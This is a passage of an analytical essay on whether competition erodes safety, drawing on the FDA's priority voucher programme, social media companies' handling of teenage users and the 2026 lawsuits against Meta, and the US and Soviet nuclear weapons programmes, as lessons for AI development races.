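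The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists breakthrough treatments, affordability and moving production to the United States to reduce foreign dependence and improve national security among the official criteria. Companies therefore had a reason to compete for the government's favour as well as for customers. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the White House repeatedly announced vouchers alongside drug companies' agreements to cut prices.

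Perrone's account of Eli Lilly's anti-obesity pill, which relies on anonymous staff, shows how a company can press a regulator. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before reviewing it. Lilly asked for one week, and Lilly and the agency settled on two. When reviewers raised concerns about gaps in the application, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Lilly was competing with Novo Nordisk, which also sold obesity drugs and had a voucher, but the account does not show that this rivalry prompted the request.

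The FDA says that voucher drugs must meet the same standards as others and that its usual review centres make the final decision. Perrone's sources instead described a vote by senior leaders in which staff reviewers had no say. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme's legality.

Reviewers could still slow the process down. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had delayed a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death. They also delayed a drug for a rare blood disorder over questions about its trial data and potential for abuse.

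By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a Reuters report that the agency had stopped advancing new applications after Makary left in May, but the health department says the pilot is continuing. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that the agency also seemed to have paused publishing its letters explaining why it turned drugs down. It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews missed anything, since Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before it was withdrawn.

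### Do drug companies race to the bottom?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts drug companies with AI developers. It argues that drug companies compete intensely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because they face strict approval rules, expensive lawsuits and customers who prefer proven medicines.

The argument is convincing for tests before approval. A company can no longer legally sell Americans a medicine made with an untested solvent, as Massengill did. But enforcement matters as much as the law. From late 2022, health authorities linked the deaths of more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia to cough syrups containing diethylene glycol and a related chemical, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

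The argument is much weaker for hazards that emerge after approval. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself gives the painkiller OxyContin as an example of a product that a company kept marketing aggressively despite knowing it was addictive. The FDA had approved the drug in 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release would discourage abuse, and the label helped the manufacturer sell it.

Companies also pay less in liability than the argument implies. In 2007, seven years after the VIGOR trial, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits, about as much as two years of Vioxx sales had brought in. Executives who weigh an uncertain future penalty against immediate sales may reasonably expect to gain more than they lose, especially if the injury is common and patients can't easily prove what caused it.

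Drug companies therefore still neglect known hazards, but later and less openly than they could before 1938. An approval system mainly protects people from dangers that the required tests can detect.

### The cost of caution

Patients can die waiting for a drug as well as from taking one, but deaths from waiting are much less likely to be reported in newspapers. In a 1973 study of the 1962 drug amendments, Peltzman, who later challenged the benefits of car safety rules, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. He concluded that the law did patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

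In the 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where several useful drugs arrived years earlier. He estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Similar drugs without this side effect did prevent deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that delay did harm, although practolol was an unfortunate example.

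The tests can also be badly chosen, and a poor test can reject a useful drug as well as pass a dangerous one. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress hastily adopted animal testing in 1938 and that researchers have relied on it ever since, although animals often respond to drugs differently from humans.

Faster reviews can save lives when the evidence is already good. One voucher went to a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut deaths by 54 percent in its trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. For a drug like that, each month of review leads to a large and fairly predictable loss of life.

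In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews after 1992 gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. The first figure converts economic gains into years of life rather than counting patients, and the second leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Still, the 1992 reforms could have been worthwhile even if Carpenter and colleagues are right that deadlines made some approvals less safe. The reforms also paid for more reviewers, whereas the FDA introduced its one- to two-month reviews after a fifth of its drug centre's staff had left within a year.

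## Social media and the contest for young users' attention

Unlike a drug company, a social media company can give millions of teenagers a new feature overnight without a regulator's approval, and it can find out within days whether they spend more time on the app. Researchers still disagree about how much social media damages adolescents' mental health, so the harm is harder to establish than it was for thalidomide. Lawsuits have forced several companies to hand over internal messages and research, which makes the competition between them easier to document.

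### How companies compete for attention

Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube are free to use. Advertisers pay for them, and the companies that run them can show more advertisements to people who spend more time on them. In 2024, advertising brought in about 98 percent of the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

Companies therefore measure engagement, meaning how often people open an app, how long they stay and what they tap. They try a change on a random sample of users, compare the sample with everyone else, and usually keep the change if it raises engagement. After a trial of Meta, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which cites testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. Such short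 tests will detect a drop in use within weeks but can easily miss a harm that takes a year to develop.

A company can also see in advance what it would lose by taking a precaution. A Meta presentation from May 2020 included a diagram with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent".

When one company finds an engaging feature, the others copy it, so a feature that keeps teenagers up at night can spread through the whole industry. In 2013 Snapchat introduced Stories, posts that disappear after a day. Instagram launched its own version under the same name in 2016, and within a year it had more users than Snapchat. TikTok's endless feed of short videos, which an algorithm chooses for each viewer, led to Instagram's Reels in 2020 and YouTube's Shorts soon afterwards.

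Removing such a feature is risky for a company because its users already have competing apps on their phones. According to a 2024 Pew survey that the New Mexico court cites, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent TikTok, 50 percent Instagram and 20 percent Facebook. These figures add up to 200 percent, so teenagers used an average of two of the four apps every day. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Meta was a monopolist, partly because people turned to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps were down, and to Meta's apps when TikTok was down.

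Users are caught in a similar trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their classmates stayed on it. They would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Many of them apparently used the app mainly because others did, so the time they spent on it is poor evidence that it made them better off.

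Teenagers are especially valuable users because they tend to stay. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a campaign group's list of court exhibits, includes a 2018 Meta estimate that a 13-year-old user was worth roughly $270 over a lifetime. According to an email on the list, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017.

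### What the companies knew

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the US government. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure referred to girls who already had such issues. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Both claims rest on teenagers' own judgements of what affected them, which can't establish cause but did give Meta a warning worth following up.

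Court cases later revealed older and more specific warnings. Witnesses in New Mexico described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and unimportant notifications "addictive-like". In August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use and 7.4 percent used the app at hours when they should probably have been asleep.

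Meta's rivals had similar information. The exhibits include a February 2018 YouTube presentation, which concluded that autoplay could be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night might help. A 2021 TikTok strategy document called compulsive use of the app "rampant".

Companies told the public much less than this. According to The Tech Oversight Project's summary of the plaintiffs' allegations, *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users in 2018 and classed 3.1 percent as severely addicted and 55 percent as mildly addicted. Meta's researchers published the 3.1 percent figure in 2019 but left out the 55 percent.

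Meta also began an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. It halted the study and did not publish the results. One employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. According to TechSpot, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methods were flawed. He could be right, since people who know they have quit an app may report feeling better because they expect to. Meta could still have published the study with that caveat.

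### Private accounts: a fix that took more than five years

Until 2021, a teenager who joined Instagram normally got a public account, which any adult could follow. Meta knew by June 2019 that this exposed children to predators. An internal document from that month, which the New Mexico court quotes, reported that teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them.

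Making teenagers' accounts private by default was an obvious precaution, and Instagram already let any user choose a private account. The plaintiffs say that Meta's growth team calculated in 2020 that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, and that the company held back for that reason. At $270 each, those users would have been worth about $400 million, or less than half a percent of Meta's 2020 revenue. This figure is rough, because the estimates of lost users and of value per user may cover different groups of teenagers.

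Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in July 2021, although the Tech Oversight Project claims that Meta began to introduce private defaults only in 2024. Instagram moved existing users under 16 to private accounts when it launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, and gave itself 60 days to do so in the United States. The fix lag was therefore about two years for new users and five years and five months for existing ones. Both figures assume that the remedy worked, although private accounts don't stop every unwanted contact.

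YouTube took three and a half years to deal with autoplay, from the presentation in February 2018 to August 2021, when it announced it would turn the feature off by default for users aged 13 to 17. YouTube remained the most popular app among American teenagers, so turning off an engaging feature by default isn't necessarily ruinous. However, YouTube was introducing Shorts at about the same time, and may have regained any lost attention that way.

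Instagram's change in July 2021 and YouTube's in August came just before Britain began to enforce a children's code that requires online services to protect children's privacy by default. The timing suggests that a rule binding every competitor did more to prompt the changes than years of internal research.

### Did companies reject safety changes because of rivals?

The documents clearly show that Meta feared losing young users, but it is less clear whether it feared losing them to a particular competitor. A 2023 presentation named Snap, Snapchat's owner, but it proposed recruiting teenagers through their school networks and did not involve a safety measure.

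In July 2020 a Meta employee asked what the company was doing about child grooming, and mentioned hearing that it happened a lot on TikTok. A colleague answered, "Child safety is an explicit non-goal this half" (Fortune, 2024). The exchange is strong evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that competition with TikTok was the cause, because the employee mentioned TikTok only as another place where grooming happened.

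In 2020, Zuckerberg rejected a safety measure for another reason, one that a company without rivals could also have given. Some of Meta's staff wanted to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the lawsuit that a group of states filed in 2023, Zuckerberg overruled them, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm.

Meta now openly blames competition, arguing in its announcement of its settlement with the states that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another" (Meta, 2026). Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it spreads the blame. But Boasberg's findings support it, and so does the private-accounts estimate, because many of the 1.5 million lost teenagers would presumably have spent the time on a rival's app. Competition probably made Meta more reluctant to protect teenagers, but the evidence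 is mostly circumstantial.

### How much harm does social media do?

Rates of depression among American teenagers have risen steeply since about 2010, when smartphones and social media were spreading. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), and the psychologist Jean Twenge believe social media is a major cause. Critics, including Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, reply that the studies mostly find small or mixed effects, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media rather than become unhappy because of it.

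Large surveys are consistent with both views. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed data on 355,358 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Twenge objected that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Neither result shows whether technology use affects well-being or the reverse.

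Experiments deal with that problem by paying randomly chosen people to stay off an app. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook before the 2018 US elections. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and a larger team, 2025) did it with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) instead compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. All three studies measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

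| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | About 1,660 adult Facebook users | Four weeks without Facebook, or no break | Well-being better by 0.09 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | 19,857 adult Facebook users | Six weeks without Facebook, or one | Emotional state better by 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | 15,585 adult Instagram users | Six weeks without Instagram, or one | Emotional state better by 0.04 |
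| Braghieri and colleagues (2022) | Students at American colleges | Facebook available at the college, or not yet | Mental health worse by 0.085 |

An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile, which few people would notice in themselves. Small shifts can still matter across a population. If doctors count the worst-off 10 percent as ill and everyone improves by 0.06, the share who are ill falls to about 9 percent, or about a tenth fewer cases.

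The New Mexico court accepted a larger estimate. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, used a 2023 survey of the state's students and the medical literature to calculate that 26 percent of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that depression leads teenagers to spend more time online. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental illness. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, had been more cautious, concluding in December 2023 that research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

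The experiments are inconclusive for teenagers because the participants were adults who gave up one app for a few weeks while their friends kept using it. If the main harm comes from a whole school socializing online, no student can escape it by quitting alone. Social media probably does a little harm to the average user and serious harm to some, but its contribution to the rise in teenage depression remains uncertain. The evidence on sexual exploitation is clearer, since investigators can usually identify the app on which an offender contacted a child.

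Uncertainty about mental health also doesn't excuse the companies entirely, since few organisations could run better experiments on this question than Meta.

### Section 230 and the verdicts of 2026

For years, these companies had little reason to worry about lawsuits in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Plaintiffs have avoided this bar by suing over the design of the apps and the lack of warnings. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. Section 230 remains in force, and the New Mexico judge took care not to restrict any particular post or advertisement.

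Two juries ruled against the companies in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded her $6 million, and Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that $3 million of it was punitive damages. Meta and YouTube both promised to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

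The New Mexico case then went to a judge, who ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. The judge adopted the comparison, treating the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. This harm also burdens families, schools, hospitals and the police, and such effects on people outside the app are an externality.

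The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, warn users of the risks, and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The order also restricts AI chatbots, which have also led to lawsuits. PBS reported that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards, and that Meta plans to appeal.

### A settlement that depends on competitors

Twenty-nine states began a federal trial against Meta in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The federal judge approved the multistate settlement for the 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social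 Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Spread over ten years, the maximum payment would be less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

Meta agreed to block teenagers from its apps between midnight and 6 a.m. and to limit them to two hours a day, unless a parent lifts these restrictions. It will also hide the number of likes and let teenagers turn off autoplay. Messages between friends are exempt from the time limits. Bansal and Hendrix point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that critics also wanted the deal to cover endless scrolling, which Meta's researchers had flagged in 2018.

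If other platforms accept terms similar to Meta's, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). About $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on rivals making comparable payments. Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap. A new app can count as a competitor that the deal must cover if it attracts at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

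These terms resemble the common rule in Gan's model of AI labs, under which each competitor slows down because the others must. Meta was willing to accept a two-hour limit whatever its rivals did, but only under the threat of a verdict. The terms don't prove that competition caused the earlier neglect, because a company that just wanted to pay less would also welcome them.

The settlement does not cover thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which are continuing, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). All four companies settled the first school case, from Kentucky, before trial, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

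### Age limits

A legal age limit removes the competitive problem more directly, because no company that obeys it can sign up the children another company turns away. Australia's limit took effect on December 10, 2025. It requires ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

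Other governments have moved in the same direction. Denmark's government announced a political agreement in November 2025 to set a minimum age of 15 for social media, and France's National Assembly voted for the same minimum in January 2026.

Age limits also have drawbacks. They cut off teenagers who find support online that they don't get at home, and to enforce them, platforms have to estimate or check users' ages, including adults'. Children can also lie about their age or move to smaller apps that the rules don't cover. The Australian total counts accounts, not children, and many children had several. It also doesn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

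## Nuclear weapons: factories, tests and accidents

Courts made Meta's internal research public within about a decade, while governments that built nuclear weapons kept comparable records secret for thirty or forty years. The nuclear arms race was the longest race between states in the twentieth century. The two main competitors, the United States and the Soviet Union, used much the same technology, but with very different results for their own people.

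### The Manhattan Project

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because physicists feared Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb were refugees from Hitler. Spending on the project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that warns AI researchers against racing an imaginary rival.

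In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts.

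Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, soon calculated that this would almost certainly not happen. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction can spread only if each new region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Where they were unsure, the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn more than a million kilograms of fissile material, and the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms.

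The physicists therefore took this precaution seriously in the middle of a war. It took only some time and paper, and the disaster would have killed them too. Few of the project's other hazards were so easy to check or so certain to affect the people in charge.

Two Los Alamos physicists died in accidents that were much easier to prevent. Both were testing how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto the core. He died 25 days later. Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was lowering half of a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died within nine days. Spacers would have held the shell open, but he had removed them. Los Alamos then stopped doing these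 experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

Racing doesn't explain these deaths very well. Germany had already surrendered, and Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. Slotin's colleagues had warned him about his methods, so bravado probably mattered more in his case, though he had picked up his habits during the wartime rush.

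The race with Germany had been one-sided since June 1942, when German leaders decided against a large bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?* gives three reasons for the decision: they expected a bomb to take three or four years, they needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. American intelligence officers found convincing evidence that Germany had no large programme only in November 1944, when they captured German documents in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

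The essay argues that the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is hard to check, since the war with Japan and distrust of the Soviet Union could have justified a large programme anyway. The project sped up after Strasbourg, even though Germany was out of the race, which suggests that fear of Germany was not the only reason for haste and that these other motives could have been enough.

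### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

Both superpowers made plutonium by irradiating uranium in reactors and dissolving it in acid to extract the plutonium. The American plant at Hanford, in Washington state, started up in 1944, and the Soviet plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, in 1948. Soviet designers had learned a lot about American methods from spies and from a report that the US government published in 1945.

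Workers at Mayak received about twenty times as much radiation as workers at Hanford. In *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers occupationally exposed*, Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues (2018) put the average dose from external sources at 0.54 sieverts for men and 0.44 for women. A sievert measures radiation by the biological harm it does, and most people get about 0.003 sieverts a year from natural sources. The National Academies' *Occupational Radiation Studies* gives an average of 0.026 sieverts for Hanford workers. In 1951 alone, Mayak workers averaged 0.3 sieverts, more than eleven times the average Hanford worker's dose over a whole career.

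The external doses exclude the plutonium that workers inhaled. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* notes that they inhaled the most between 1949 and 1958, when they had no personal respirators. At least 43 workers also developed acute radiation sickness, according to *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*.

Hanford's workers also faced some risk from radiation. In *Ionising radiation and solid cancer mortality among United States nuclear facility workers*, Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues pooled records of 101,363 people at Hanford and four other sites. The death rate from lung cancer rose by 65 percent per sievert, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 130 percent. At that rate, the average Hanford dose would raise the risk by less than 2 percent, and the average Mayak dose would raise it by about a third, not counting any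 inhaled plutonium.

The total radioactivity released by a weapons factory is a misleading measure of the danger to people living nearby. Hanford's reactors released about 110 million curies into the Columbia River, according to the campaign group Columbia Riverkeeper (2026). Mayak released 2.75 million curies into the Techa, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. But most of Hanford's waste was short-lived and entered one of the largest rivers in North America, while the Techa is a small river that villagers drank from. About a fifth of the radioactivity Mayak released into it came from strontium, which lodges in bone.

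More than 30,000 people lived in villages along the Techa (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023, *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*). Mayak dumped about 95 percent of the radioactivity between March 1950 and November 1951. In August 1951 officials banned the use of river water in Metlino, the nearest village, but they did not dig wells in the others until 1953 and 1954. By then the villagers had probably taken in most of the strontium they ever would. Officials evacuated Metlino in 1956 but never evacuated Muslyumovo, 78 kilometres from the plant. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites an estimate that radiation caused about 20 of 50 recorded leukaemia deaths.

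On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed, which Peace Magazine's *Lessons from Mayak* attributes to poor maintenance. The accident, known as the Kyshtym disaster after a nearby town, released about 2 million curies into the air. Officials evacuated the closest villages within about ten days, but thousands of other people waited months. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

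### The Green Run

Hanford is the better example of people dropping a precaution because of a rival. In September 1949 American aircraft detected debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Intelligence officers hoped to estimate Soviet plutonium production by tracking the gases that Soviet factories released, and they needed a similar cloud to practise on.

In December 1949, Hanford staff deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. They dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, so far more of its radioactive iodine remained. They also bypassed the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust. The stack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, according to ACHRE, a presidential committee that investigated radiation experiments. Nobody told the farmers downwind. Goodman, a physicist who studied the release, notes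 that the government kept it secret until 1986 and did not acknowledge its intelligence purpose until 1993.

The Green Run is close to conclusive evidence that rivalry weakened safety, since the staff deliberately gave up two working precautions to learn about a rival. But it accounted for only about 1 percent of the 739,000 curies of iodine-131 that the National Park Service attributes to Hanford between 1944 and 1972. Most of the rest came from ordinary production in the early years, before the plant had good filters.

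It is uncertain how much harm the iodine did. The National Park Service blames the Green Run for cancers among people who lived downwind. But a federally funded study published in 2004 found no link between estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease among about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children. The dose estimates were rough, so the study could have missed a small effect.

### Why was Mayak so much worse?

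*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the high doses at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. Ignorance of the long-term effects may be part of the explanation, but managers knew that the doses were high because the plant monitored its workers' exposure from the beginning. American scientists had recognised the danger of plutonium by early 1944, before they had much of it.

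The Soviet Union was also behind, with no bomb until August 1949, when the United States had already used two. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a fairly capable laggard with high enmity takes this kind of risk. The timing fits only partly, because the average dose at Mayak was still 0.3 sieverts two years after the Soviet test. It then fell to 0.05 sieverts by 1960, even as the arms race sped up. Safer equipment and more experienced staff can evidently reduce harm while a race continues.

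Britain was also behind the United States, which makes it a useful comparison. Workers at Sellafield, its plutonium factory, received an average dose of about 0.13 sieverts, according to the National Academies. That is five times the Hanford average and a quarter of the Mayak average. The comparison is rough because the groups cover different years and kinds of work, but it suggests that being behind explains some of the gap between Hanford and Mayak, and the Soviet political system explains much of the rest.

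Prisoners and soldiers built Mayak under the supervision of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief. Its staff lived in a closed city they could not freely leave, and nearby villagers had no independent court or newspaper to complain to. Hanford's neighbours knew little more about the plant than Mayak's did, but its workers could quit, and many did. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford and ran it until 1946, also expected to keep doing business in America after the war. Big Think contrasts the Soviet cover-up with the American government's long reports on Hanford's releases. That contrast is fair for the period after 1986, but by then Hanford had been running for more than forty years.

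### Castle Bravo and fallout from tests

The United States carried out nearly 200 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1962, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The most powerful was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb explosion at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device seven months earlier.

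The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was a form they had assumed would barely react, but it reacted strongly. That was an honest mistake, but the commanders' decision to go ahead with the test is harder to excuse. Hours earlier, forecasters had reported that the winds had become less favourable and might carry fallout toward inhabited islands. The commanders' scientific director was Alvin Graves, who had survived a large dose of radiation while standing next to Slotin in 1946.

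Radioactive ash fell like snow on the people of Rongelap, about 100 miles from the explosion. Many of them developed burns and lost hair. The Navy evacuated the islanders about two days later, although it had already removed 28 American servicemen from another atoll. The ash also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the official danger zone. Its radio operator died that September. Ten days after the test, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, announced that the islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" and had no burns.

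The race with the Soviet Union explains why the United States wanted the bomb, but it hardly explains the haste that morning. Waiting a day or two for better winds would have made no difference to the race, though it would have been expensive and annoying for a task force of more than 10,000 people.

Fallout from the tests in Nevada harmed Americans as well. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published dose estimates which implied that the fallout would eventually cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. The AEC assured people who lived near the test site that they were in no danger. After fallout spoiled some of Kodak's film and the company threatened to sue in 1951, the AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance where fallout might land. It gave no such warning to dairy farmers, whose milk carried radioactive iodine to children.

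### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In early nuclear bombs, the plutonium or uranium core was a separate part, and the crew inserted it only when they might need the weapon. A bomb that crashed without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States switched to sealed weapons, which had the core already inside and were ready at any time. The Air Force also began to keep some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, because it feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground. These changes made retaliation faster and more certain but also made accidents more dangerous.

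On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through several of its arming steps. A switch that the crew had left in the "safe" position kept it from exploding. The other bomb broke apart in a muddy field, where searchers found its switch turned to "arm". Engineers later attributed this to the impact. In a 1969 memo that stayed secret until 2013, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

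Five years later, on January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with the plane refuelling it over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died. Of the four hydrogen bombs on board, one landed intact and one sank in the sea. The conventional explosives in the other two went off and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. Afterwards Robert McNamara, by then secretary of defense, wanted to end the flights. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the government reduced the flights to four aircraft a day.

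One of those aircraft caught fire on January 21, 1968, and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated, and plutonium contaminated the ice. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on alert the next day. The flights had continued for seven years after the Goldsboro accident, and they stopped only after this embarrassing accident on the territory of Denmark, an ally that officially banned nuclear weapons. By then the flights were also less useful, because the United States had hundreds of missiles in underground silos and on submarines.

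These flights pass every hoop test for the claim that the race caused neglect of safety. Officials knew that bombers crashed, could have kept them on the ground, and feared a Soviet surprise attack. Some of them would argue that the risk was worth taking, because a bomber force that the Soviet Union could destroy in one strike might have invited war. This objection has some force for 1961 but much less for 1968.

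### Always and never

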